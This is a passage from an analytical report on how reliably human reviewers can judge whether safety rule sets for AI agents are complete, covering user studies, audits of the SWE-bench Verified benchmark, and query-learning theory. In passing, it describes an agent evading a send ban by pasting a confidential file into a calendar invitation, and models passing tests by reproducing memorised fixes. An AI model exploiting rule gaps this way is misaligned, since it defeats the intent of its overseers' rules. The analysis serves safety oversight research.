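Each person judged 30 specifications after a tutorial with practice questions, and earned money for every correct answer. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three options would have averaged 33%, and calling every specification valid would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

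Participants tended to err towards approval. On average, they judged most valid specifications correctly but missed more than half of those that allowed a losing plan, and the difference between right and wrong answers was large in both cases. Some of the misses were answers of "no plan can satisfy it" rather than "valid".

Confidence was almost no guide to accuracy, since participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right. The 13 who knew formal methods, the field that uses such specifications, were highly confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A developer would therefore gain little by trusting only the confident approvals.

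Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Such a plan shows that the specification allows blue to win, but not that it rules out every loss. They also cite psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information and tend to favour the status quo.

### Misreading the rules

A reviewer can also miss a gap by misunderstanding what the rules permit. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied such misunderstandings in linear temporal logic, a related language that engineers use to specify software and robot behaviour. They began the project after attending a talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

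One study tested two groups of students on a logic course and one group of researchers with experience of the logic. When translating formulas into English, the two student groups got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. All three groups made more errors when translating English into formulas. Both student groups got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong.

When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". In the office example, a formula might say that if the agent reads the confidential file, it must not send anything until it has anonymised the contents. Without "always" in front, the formula applies only to the first action. It would forbid r, s but permit o, r, s, because the second sequence doesn't start with reading. A reviewer who reads the formula as if "always" were there would miss the gap.

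Some students also misread "until". In this logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but about half of the students in one group missed this. If a formula says that the agent must not send the file until it has anonymised it, an agent that never anonymises the file breaks the rule, even if it never sends anything. A reviewer who reads "until" in its everyday sense would miss this overreach.

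Another formula required that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. Several people translated this as "the light blinks forever", overlooking that the formula also allows the light never to come on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided the mistake if they had also had to give one sequence that fits the formula and one that does not.

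These researchers also asked whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula, which resembles a membership query because it concerns one case. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people were more accurate than in the capture-the-flag study, though these participants had two options instead of three and all had some training. There were again signs that people leaned towards approval. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, which involved sequences that did not satisfy the formula.

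### Making people look for examples

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, tested whether people judge specifications better if they have to produce examples first. The researchers recruited 55 people and used a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. For each of ten specifications, participants judged whether it guaranteed a win.

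Two groups had to draw plans to support their answers. They needed three plans that obeyed the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. The software showed one of these groups whether each plan obeyed the specification. A control group did not have to draw plans before answering.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
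| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |

The people who drew examples took about twice as long, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. A rough 95% interval for the effect of examples with feedback, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from 6 points worse than the control group to 16 points better.

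Two scoring choices may also have hidden some of the benefit. The researchers excluded four of the 17 controls and one of the 16 people with feedback for giving up on the task, which probably raised the control average more. The feedback group could guess after three failed attempts to draw a plan, and the researchers marked all of those guesses wrong (8 of 160 questions).

Overall accuracy was 65% in this study, compared with 45% in 2023, but the studies differed too much to show that people had improved. Participants in the later study had two options, so guessing would have scored 50% instead of 33%. The studies also used different games and specifications, and the later one excluded people who gave up.

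People did not clearly lean towards approval again, since whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict whether they judged it correctly. The evidence for a general approval bias is therefore mixed, but 62% to 67% accuracy is still far too low to rely on one person's judgement that a rule set is safe.

The plans people drew suggest why the exercise helped so little. Three winning plans are easy to find even when the specification also allows a loss. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved such a specification were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. Their examples were valid, but to see the gap they needed a plan that obeyed the specification and still lost.

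Some people correctly rejected a specification but supported their answer with a losing plan that the specification already ruled out. A learner would have received that plan as a false counterexample. Accuracy can therefore overstate the detection rate, which counts only answers that name a real gap.

One participant took a more promising approach, looking for ways the specification could fail instead of plans that worked. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the specification would allow it, then checked whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such failures might help, but they did not test this.

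### Experts who checked a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified shows what experienced software engineers missed in a real project, whereas the capture-the-flag tasks were artificial. The original SWE-bench measures whether AI models can fix real bugs in open-source Python software. The model is given a bug description and the code, and its fix must pass a set of hidden tests. The tests serve as a rule set for fixes, and they are flawed if they reject a correct fix or accept a wrong one.

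OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a "human-validated subset" of 500 problems from the benchmark. To select them, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three people independently checking each one for faults such as tests so specific that they might reject a correct fix.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a new audit of 138 of those 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct fixes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

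The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a model more likely to fail, so the sample probably had a higher proportion of faulty tests than the benchmark as a whole. But even if every other problem were sound, the 82 faulty ones would be 16% of the problems that had passed the original review. There may be more among the problems o3 solved. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of the original bug fixes from their training data, and a model that does so can pass a test that wrongly rejects every alternative.

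In this report's terms, these faults are overreach, not gaps. The audit was poorly suited to finding gaps because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, and a test that wrongly accepts bad fixes makes a problem easier to pass. The figures also don't give a detection rate, because they don't show how many faulty tests the original reviewers caught. They do show that three experts can approve a test with a serious fault even when they know what kind of fault to look for. The second review had more people on each problem, and the model's failures had already narrowed down which problems to examine.

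### Whether training and better displays would help

Most of the people who judged the capture-the-flag specifications were new to formal logic. Trained reviewers might do better, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2023 study, people who knew formal methods scored higher, although the correlation was weak (0.28). In the 2024 study, familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference. The researchers in the linear temporal logic study made fewer errors than the students, but they answered fewer questions, and some of the wording was clearer.

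The kind of experience people have seems to affect how accurately they interpret specifications. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) tested how people reason about Z, another formal language, and found that their reasoning varied with the wording of a specification and with their own experience. According to Siu and colleagues, years of practice best predicted accuracy in this work, while short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. They add that formal-methods experts may have little practice at checking specifications by hand, and that training in auditing might be more useful.

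Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose work involves finding cases that follow the rules but defeat their purpose. This seems sensible for safety policies too, but neither study tested such people.

A better display might also help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text, and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Translating a rule into English spares the reviewer from reading symbols, but the reviewer still has to think of a plan that obeys the rule and loses. Other displays could help reviewers find such plans, for instance by showing unusual ones that only just satisfy the specification. Both papers suggest ideas of this kind but don't test them.

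### How far the results apply to AI safety rules

A real policy review should be easier than these tasks in some ways. Reviewers can take weeks, consult records of past incidents, and use existing lists of harms the way the business students used the master list. They usually read ordinary prose and may know the system well.

Other features make gaps in safety rules harder to spot. The games had a fixed grid and a winning condition that anyone could state in a sentence. An AI agent can act in far more ways, and reviewers may disagree about which of its actions are unacceptable. The business students only had to recall what they themselves wanted, whereas a safety reviewer may also have to anticipate what an attacker would try.

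The rates at which people omit goals cannot be converted directly into the rate at which reviewers would notice a gap in a rule set. A reviewer needs to name only one gap to show that the set is incomplete, which is easier than listing everything. But a policy that several people have already revised probably covers the harms that come to mind first, so most reviewers may miss the gaps that remain.

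Developers could adapt the fault-tree experiment to measure how well their own reviewers notice omissions. They could remove a rule from a finished policy, ask reviewers whether the policy is complete, and count how many name a behaviour the missing rule would have forbidden. This would probably overestimate how often reviewers notice gaps, because a whole missing rule should be easier to notice than a flaw in the wording of one that is still there.

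## Why the same question gets different answers

Suppose someone asks whether the office agent's rules are complete and hears "yes" on Monday and "no" on Thursday. L* cannot reconcile these answers because it assumes that U does not change between questions. The reviewer may have misread a log on Monday, or Thursday's question may have used different words or followed different examples. The reviewer may also have met a new kind of case on Tuesday and formed a view on it. Or Thursday's answer may have come from a colleague who has always been stricter.

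| Cause | Does "is it complete?" have a true answer? | Does asking again reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Yes | Usually, because the slip is unlikely to recur |
| Wording or order | Yes, if the wording only affects how well people search; otherwise only under a stated wording | Only if the wording or order changes |
| Standard still forming | Not yet | Only once the reviewer has seen more cases |
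| Lasting disagreement | One for each person | Only if someone else answers |

### Slips and close calls

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues measured how often people change their answer to the same moral question. In each of ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, these pairs appeared twice per session, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 52 people who made at least half of the choices.

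On the three easy repeated pairs, over 99% of all choices favoured the same patient, and people departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Given the reported averages and spreads, two answers from the same person to the same contested pair would differ about one time in five.

How close the two patients were predicted unstable answers better than slips or haste did. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and people were less stable when the two patients' weighted totals were closer (a correlation of 0.43 on the contested pairs). Slips explain little of the instability. After each choice, a window named the chosen patient and offered to go back, and people went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the contested pairs. Haste doesn't explain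 it either, since on the most evenly split pair people took longer when they gave their less usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave their usual one (9.1 seconds).

When a reviewer answers wrongly by mistake, their true answer hasn't changed, and asking again will probably expose the mistake. Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time while applying the same standard throughout. Similarly, a safety reviewer who is equally torn about a behaviour has not decided whether it belongs in U, so repeating the question will not reveal a verdict, however often it is asked.

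A reviewer's judgement on a whole rule set is less stable than their judgement on any one case, because whether the set is "exactly right" depends on every contested case. If there are ten such cases and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of repeating each verdict, they have about an 11% chance of repeating all ten.

Active learning algorithms also tend to choose contested cases, because these show most precisely where a person draws the line. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that anyone using such an algorithm should first consider how much people's preferences and responses are likely to vary.

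Boerstler and colleagues also tested how this instability affects a rule learned from people's answers. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. With the more flexible of the two model types they used, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to so few answers, since even models fitted to answers generated by a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The rest suggests that people decided differently in different sessions.

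Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, and the researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. But they fitted the models for comparing different people to all of each participant's sessions, which gave those models up to ten times as much data as the models for comparing a person with themselves. The comparison therefore probably understates how consistent people are with themselves.

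These participants had nothing at stake, and many recruits dropped out, so the rates may not hold for professional reviewers. The difference between easy and contested cases seems more likely to hold. Reviewers will probably give consistent answers about an agent that emails passwords to a stranger and less consistent ones about an agent that sends a colleague a summary.

### Wording, order and earlier cases

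Wording can change how hard people look for gaps. For example, the warning in Bond and colleagues' study led more students to extend their lists. The students presumably had the same goals with or without the warning, so there was a true answer, and the warning brought more of them closer to it.

Wording can also change what people count as unacceptable. For example, an agent might send out a summary of a confidential file without names. A reviewer may say no when asked whether the agent "leaked client data" but yes when asked whether it "sent out material from a confidential file". If the reviewer stands by both answers, the behaviour is unacceptable under one description and acceptable under the other, so whether a rule set that permits it is complete depends on which description the developer adopts.

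People's answers can also change with what they have just seen or heard. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier kidney study in which judgements varied with the feedback people received and who it came from. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of people grading a language model's output, describes a participant who twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't think it deserved, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A learner given those grades would have detected no conflict, even though the participant's opinion had changed.

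Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which the order of the options biased a model's choice of the best response and seemingly harmless formatting changes affected a model's output.

A developer has to vary the wording and the order of a question to detect their effects, because an identical question may push the reviewer the same way every time. Boerstler and colleagues varied the layout of their repeated pairs, so some of the instability they measured may come from layout instead of the passage of time.

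### Standards that form during judging

Shankar and colleagues mainly studied how people arrive at their standards. They asked nine practitioners who built products with language models to create automatic checks for a model's output, and gave them up to 40 minutes. The model's task was to extract up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, some suggested by a language model, and graded outputs as good or bad. Software then picked the checks that best matched their grades.

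Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Two people graded outputs before choosing criteria, and one of them found rules that were missing from the model's instructions. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

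Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria are. A reviewer may therefore be asked whether a safety rule set is complete before seeing the cases that would change their mind. They may honestly answer "yes", and would give the same answer if asked again a minute later.

L* is poorly suited to a reviewer whose standards change during grading. Several participants wanted to go back and change earlier grades, but L* keeps every answer without revisiting it. Its final automaton could therefore combine early answers based on one standard with later answers based on another.

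The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how often. The two participants who relaxed "all" to "most" moved their criterion towards what the model was already doing. A safety reviewer who did the same could accept a violation because it was common.

*Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) models a simpler version of this process mathematically. In its example, a person sorts web pages by whether they are about basketball. This is easy until a page about basketball jerseys appears, and the person answers "I don't know". After seeing more pages like it, the person suddenly decides how to treat them all, which the paper calls an *epiphany*.

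In the model, the cases a person is unsure about fall into regions, such as pages about basketball clothing. Each time the learner asks about a new case from a region the person is still unsure about, the person has an epiphany with probability β and can then answer every question about that region. Otherwise the person abstains. Repeating a question can't trigger an epiphany, so the learner has to find new cases from the same region.

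On average, it takes 1/β questions to settle a region. If β is 0.1, this is ten questions, though there is a 12% chance that the region is still unsettled after 20. For a single region, Huang and colleagues bound the total number of questions by the sum of three terms:

- the usual bound for an oracle who can answer everything;
- the bound for learning only the cases the person can already answer;
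- (3/β) ln(4/δ), where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts.

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 131 questions. In the worst case, the person starts out unsure about everything and the learner gets no information until the epiphany, so the number of questions must depend on 1/β. The learner doesn't have to wait for the epiphany if the remaining candidate rules agree about the unsettled region, or if cases in that region are so rare that getting them wrong keeps the overall error within the limit. The second exception is less reassuring for safety rules, because a rare behaviour can still do great harm.

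The model assumes that people abstain until they have a view and never change it afterwards, but Shankar and colleagues' participants met neither assumption. Those who relaxed the proper-noun criterion sounded unsure while grading, but they still graded by the stricter version before they wanted to change it. A learner that relies on people answering "I don't know" would have received only those grades, with no sign that the participants' standard was still forming.

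### Disagreement that lasts

Two people can each have a firm standard and still disagree. In Boerstler and colleagues' most evenly split pair, 52.9% of all choices favoured one patient and 47.1% the other, but the average person was 86.4% stable. If everyone had tossed a coin each time, that figure would have been only about 60%. Most participants therefore had a fairly firm answer, and their answers differed.

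In a study by Shankar and colleagues, all nine participants wanted to keep entities with hashtags out of an AI system's output, but two of them interpreted that rule in different ways. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one thought the model should not extract Nike at all, while the other wanted it to extract Nike without the hash symbol. The language model that turned the rule into a program wrote one that only looked for the symbol, a check that matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

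This program has a gap by the first participant's standard, because it permits an output that lists "Nike" without the symbol, but it has no gap by the second's. The first participant also said they were unsure how to treat hashtags, so their reading may not have been final. But if both kept to their readings, they could each answer a completeness query correctly and consistently and still give opposite answers. A vote could choose between the answers, but it wouldn't expose a mistake, because neither participant would have made one. Asking either of them again would only confirm their earlier answer.

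An organisation can set a single standard by giving one person or committee the authority to decide. "Complete" then means complete by that standard, and users or regulators with a different one may still find gaps. The other three problems remain, because whoever decides can still make mistakes, react to wording, or meet a case they have never considered.

### Letting the oracle answer "unsettled"

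Learning theory can represent unclear cases by letting the oracle answer a membership query with "unacceptable", "acceptable" or "unsettled". U then contains only the behaviours settled as unacceptable, A contains those settled as acceptable, and all others are unsettled.

A *validity query* replaces the equivalence query. The learner asks whether H contains all of U and nothing from A. If not, the oracle returns a settled behaviour that H misclassifies. The learner therefore has to classify the settled behaviours correctly but can classify the others either way. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* uses this version of the problem, and other papers call this kind of oracle an *inexperienced* or *incomplete* teacher.

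The third answer can also represent disagreement between people who are each certain. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* starts with a set of acceptable targets and treats a case as unknown when only some of them include it. If each reviewer's standard is one of these targets, a behaviour is settled only when all the reviewers agree on it.

In that paper, however, the learner must finish with one of the targets, which can be harder than getting the settled cases right. Suppose one reviewer would let the office agent send both summaries and extracts of a confidential file, and another would forbid both. A rule set that forbids summaries but permits extracts can still get every settled case right, because the reviewers disagree about both kinds of message, but it doesn't match either reviewer's standard.

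Adding a fifth action to the office example shows how the third answer works. This action, partial anonymising (p), removes names but leaves job titles and dates. The reviewers agree that sending after reading is acceptable if the agent has fully anonymised the file and unacceptable if it has done nothing to it. They can't decide whether it is acceptable to read, partially anonymise and then send the file (r, p, s). A sequence is unsettled if it contains a send they can't decide about and no clearly unacceptable send. Of the 625 sequences of four actions, 85 are unacceptable, 527 are acceptable and 13 are unsettled.

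Unmodified L* cannot handle this, because it has to determine which histories lead to the same state. Sending is acceptable at the start, unacceptable after r, and unsettled after r, p. The history r, p could therefore lead to the starting state or to the state reached by r, but those two states must be different, so the learner has to choose where to put r, p. The *L#* paper's algorithm passes such choices to a solver, a program that searches for the smallest automaton consistent with all the answers.

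In this example, exactly two automata with three states fit the settled cases. One treats partial anonymising like full anonymising and permits all 13 unsettled sequences, while the other treats it like checking a calendar and forbids them all. Both pass the validity query, and the reviewers' answers give no reason to prefer either. If nobody intervenes, the agent's policy on partly anonymised files will depend on which automaton the solver finds first.

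The original faulty rule forbids sending only immediately after reading, so it still permits r, o, s, which everyone agrees is unacceptable. A reviewer can therefore give a true and useful answer about other gaps despite uncertainty about partial anonymising.

The third answer makes the computation harder. Even deciding whether some automaton with a given number of states fits the settled cases is NP-hard, though it is often manageable in practice. The *L#* paper's algorithm solved almost every problem in one standard collection within 200 seconds, while an earlier method solved only about half.

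*Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994) also requires the learner to work out what the teacher does not know. For the office agent, this takes an automaton with six states, of which three are acceptable, two are unsettled and one is breached. An agent with this automaton could recognise that sending a partly anonymised file is doubtful and ask a person first. With either of the three-state automata, the agent would send the file or refuse without any sign that reviewers were unsure.

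Frazier and colleagues show that this kind of learning is possible for several types of target, including boxes (sets defined by a range for each of several measurements). But the teacher's ignorance makes some targets much harder to learn, such as conjunctions of Horn clauses (if-then rules with a single conclusion). Learning these from a partly ignorant teacher is as hard as learning DNF, a much more general class made up of alternatives that each list several conditions.

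An unsettled region differs from a random scattering of missing answers. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, a coin flip determines for each case whether the oracle will always answer "I don't know", so the missing answers follow no pattern, although the true verdicts still exist. Reviewers' doubts about partial anonymising do follow a pattern, and a developer can use that pattern to see which decision to ask for.

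### When too much is unsettled

Allowing "unsettled" as a third answer makes it easy to call a rule set complete. If the office reviewers marked every send after reading as unsettled, U would be empty, and a rule set that forbids nothing would pass the validity query. Even conscientious reviewers may leave many cases unsettled, and those may be the cases where the agent most needs a rule.

*Learning with unreliable boundary queries* describes conditions under which unclear cases do little harm. The oracle that answers the learner's questions may be wrong or say "don't care" near the boundary of the concept being learned. The paper assumes that the examples the learner must classify never fall there, on the grounds that typical cases often lie well away from a fuzzy boundary. An AI agent may often face cases near the boundary, because users might ask it to send partly anonymised files every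 day and an attacker could look for unclear cases on purpose.

Developers can answer the objection by asking the stricter question of whether H forbids everything that is not in A. The *L#* paper lists this question among the *containment queries* that an earlier algorithm used. To pass, the rules must also forbid every behaviour that reviewers leave unsettled. A large unsettled region therefore makes completeness harder to achieve, and the empty rule set fails.

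In the office example, the automaton that treats partial anonymising like a calendar check passes under the stricter question, and the other fails. The agent then can't send a partly anonymised file until the reviewers decide it's acceptable. A developer who wants to allow it has a reason to show the reviewers more examples, which takes 1/β questions on average in Huang and colleagues' model.

Forbidding every doubtful behaviour can cause harm, for example if the agent withholds an urgent warning because the warning quotes a confidential file. The developer could instead have the agent refer unsettled cases to a person, and could report how common those cases are whenever claiming that the rules are complete. Counting possible sequences is a poor way to measure this, because the 13 unsettled sequences are only 2% of those with four actions but could account for half of what the agent does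 in practice.

The stricter question also depends on reviewers admitting when they are unsure. Boerstler and colleagues' participants had to choose one of the two patients, so their answers could not show who was undecided. Reviewers who are each sure of a different reading of a rule have no reason to abstain, so developers would find the disagreement only by having several people judge the same case. And if reviewers lean towards approval, they may put doubtful behaviours in A, which the rules can permit even under the stricter question.

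## Replacing the question with random samples

A reviewer who cannot say whether a whole rule set is right may still be able to say whether one behaviour is acceptable. Angluin proposed a substitute for equivalence queries that needs only judgements of single behaviours. In a *sampled equivalence test*, the learner draws behaviours at random, has the reviewer judge each one, and compares the verdicts with the rule set. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner proceeds as though the reviewer had accepted the whole rule set. Knobe and Knobe had already used such tests in a 1976 method for learning grammars.

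### How many samples replace one answer

The developer chooses two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest share of disagreement between the rule set and the target that the developer will tolerate. The second, δ, is the acceptable risk of ending up with a rule set worse than that. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

q_i = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉

behaviours, where the brackets mean rounding up.

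To see where this comes from, suppose that a proposed rule set disagrees with the target on more than a share ε of the behaviours that the learner might draw. One draw fails to reveal a disagreement with probability less than 1 − ε, and q independent draws all fail with probability less than (1 − ε)^q. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−εq), and substituting q_i for q gives at most δ/2^i. The risk of accepting a bad rule set is therefore at most δ/2 at the first query, δ/4 at the second, and so on. These risks add up to no more than δ, however many queries the learner makes. The count has to start at i = 1, because starting at zero would double this limit. *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* (Yarullin and Obiedkov, 2020) restates the formula with the count starting at 1.

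With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 draws, the tenth takes 993, and all ten take 6,813. At ten seconds a judgement, the first query takes about an hour and all ten take about 19 hours. The actual number of draws is usually lower, because the learner stops drawing as soon as it finds a disagreement. A developer who wants to test one finished rule set doesn't need to spread the risk over several queries, so 300 draws are enough.

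Each proposed rule set needs to be tested on new random samples, because the learner has already adjusted it to fit the earlier verdicts. Its agreement with those verdicts is therefore not evidence that it is right.

### What acceptance guarantees

With these settings, the learner has at least a 95% chance of producing a rule set that disagrees with the target on no more than 1% of behaviours drawn in the same way. Learning theorists call this *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The rule set may still have gaps, as long as the gaps and the overreach together make up no more than 1% of those behaviours.

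The 95% describes the whole learning procedure, not the probability that a particular handwritten policy is good given that it passed a test. Suppose a developer tests 100 policies, and 95 of them disagree with the target on slightly more than 1% of behaviours. If 5% of those 95 pass the test, about five bad policies pass along with the five good ones.

A developer who cares only about completeness can have the reviewer judge only the draws that the rules permit, because a behaviour that the rules already forbid can't be a gap. If the rules forbid 40% of the draws, this saves 40% of the judging and still limits gaps to a share ε of everything drawn.

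Random sampling has an advantage over asking a reviewer whether a policy is complete, since nobody knows how often reviewers miss gaps. If the verdicts on the sampled cases are correct, the chance that the sample reveals a gap of a given size can be calculated.

| Share of drawn behaviours that are gaps | Chance that 369 draws include one | Draws the formula requires at the first query |
|---|---|---|
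| 1 in 100 | 97.5% | 369 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 3,689 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 36,889 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 3,688,880 |

### Rare harms

The last row of the table is the difficult case for safety. Judging 3.7 million behaviours at ten seconds each would take a reviewer 1,281 eight-hour days, or about five working years. Yet an agent that handles ten million requests daily would commit a one-in-a-million harm about ten times a day.

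Angluin's own example shows that the guarantee can offer little protection against rare harms. She returns to the search for one unacceptable behaviour among 2ⁿ, where an exact answer can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For a PAC result, the number of random draws needed grows only in proportion to n. If the unacceptable behaviour appears in the draws, the learner forbids it. Otherwise, the learner forbids an arbitrary behaviour it has not seen. The resulting rule then permits the only harmful behaviour and forbids a harmless one, but it counts as a success because both are rare.

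A rule set that forbids nothing can pass in the same way if fewer than 1% of the drawn behaviours are unacceptable, because it disagrees with the target only on those. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2019), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, ran into this problem when they used sampling to learn the kind of general claims that attribute exploration puts to an expert. Their test draws a random combination of properties and checks whether it is consistent with the claims. Most combinations are not. In a data set of 101 animals, for example, no animal has both two legs and four. Yarullin and Obiedkov calculate that at most about 0.5% of the combinations in that data set are consistent, so a learner that rejects every combination has an error below 1% without having learned anything about animals.

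Borchmann and colleagues respond by testing the conclusions that follow from the learned claims. In one example with four properties, a faulty set of claims misclassifies two of the 16 possible combinations but leads to a wrong conclusion from five of the 16. One draw therefore has a 5/16 chance of exposing the fault when the conclusions are checked, up from 2/16.

To measure how much the ordinary test can leave out, they also estimated *recall*, the share of combinations from which the learned claims yield everything they should. On the animal data, three runs with ε and δ both at 0.1 had recalls of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.00. With ε at 0.01, recall rose to between 0.88 and 0.91. These runs don't contradict the guarantee, which doesn't cover recall, but a developer who took "90% accurate" to mean "90% complete" would have been badly wrong.

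### Where the samples come from

The guarantee applies only to behaviours drawn the way the test drew them. In the office example, one of the 64 sequences of three actions is a gap. Fifty uniform draws from those sequences miss it 46% of the time. When the same rule is tested on sequences of four actions, nine of 256 are gaps, and fifty uniform draws miss them all only 17% of the time.

The rule that stops applying after fifty intervening actions is a more extreme case. A tester who draws sequences of 52 actions uniformly has about one chance in 2 × 10³¹, on each draw, of finding the shortest sequence the rule misses. An agent that reads a file in the morning, does routine work and emails the file in the afternoon could produce that sequence every day.

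Obiedkov and Sertkaya (2025), in *PAC Learning of Concept Inclusions for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, measured how much the choice of distribution matters. Their program learns general facts, such as that everything in one category also belongs to another, and uses them to fill in missing entries in a database. One version drew its questions uniformly, while the other picked a random individual from the database and built a question from the database's record of that individual. They report the average share of correct answers that the database could then return, once with all categories weighted equally and once with large categories weighted more.

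| How the program chose its questions | ε | Equal weight per category | More weight to large categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | – | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Uniformly | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Uniformly | 0.005 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| From the database | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Under uniform sampling, halving ε roughly doubled the number of samples but made almost no difference. Drawing the questions from the same distribution as the data removed most of the remaining errors. A simulated expert answered every question correctly, so this improvement came from the change in distribution.

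For a safety policy, the obvious equivalent is to draw behaviours from logs of the system in use. How well the result holds after deployment depends on how much use changes. If no behaviour becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the logs, a disagreement of 1% in the test can grow to at most 10%. If some behaviours never occurred in the logs, the test doesn't cover them. New features and new users produce such behaviours, and the rules can too. For example, an agent forbidden to send a file directly may start pasting its contents into a calendar invitation. An attacker who finds a gap can use it every time, however rare it was in the sample.

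### When the judge is wrong

The formula also assumes that reviewers' verdicts are correct. If reviewers overlook a random 30% of the violations they see, a draw that lands on a gap exposes it with probability 0.7. Replacing ε with 0.7ε in the derivation raises the number of draws for the first query from 369 to 527. Random oversights like these make the method slower but do not undermine it.

False alarms can also make the learner keep revising rules that are already right. If a reviewer wrongly condemns 1% of the acceptable behaviours, a correct rule set that permits all of them has only about a 2.5% chance of getting through 369 draws without an objection. A second person should therefore check each disagreement before the learner acts on it, which is practical because there are far fewer disagreements than draws.

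A larger sample doesn't help if the reviewer never recognises a certain kind of violation. If the reviewer thinks a calendar check makes it safe to send a file, the faulty office rule passes whether the sample has 369 draws or 369 million. If reviewers miss 30% of violations at random, 158 extra draws make up for it, but extra draws don't help if the missed 30% are all of one kind that reviewers never recognise.

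Developers could partly tell these cases apart by mixing known violations of several kinds into the sample and counting how often reviewers catch each kind. This can measure blind spots only for kinds of violation that somebody on the team already recognises.

### Fewer samples for the same guarantee

Angluin's formula requires more draws than necessary when the learner makes many queries, because it halves the permitted risk with each query. Yarullin and Obiedkov instead allow the i-th query a risk of δ/(i(i + 1)). These risks also add up to δ, since 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and the middle terms cancel. The number of draws is then about (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln(i(i + 1))), which grows much more slowly with i than Angluin's.

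For ten queries with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the total falls only slightly, from 6,813 draws to 6,262. For a hundred queries, it falls from about 380,000 to about 103,000. Yarullin and Obiedkov prove that no other way of dividing the risk gives a total that grows more slowly with the number of queries, although some reduce it by a constant factor. If it were known in advance that the learner would make at most ten queries, each could get an equal share of the risk, and 5,300 draws would be enough.

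They also measured the effect, using a program to answer the questions. On 80 artificial data sets, the average number of questions fell from 91,249 to between 41,000 and 44,000, depending on how they divided the risk. On the animal data with ε = 0.01, it fell from 248,305 to between 19,905 and 45,836, partly because the new runs happened to need fewer rounds of revision (90 to 137, compared with 201).

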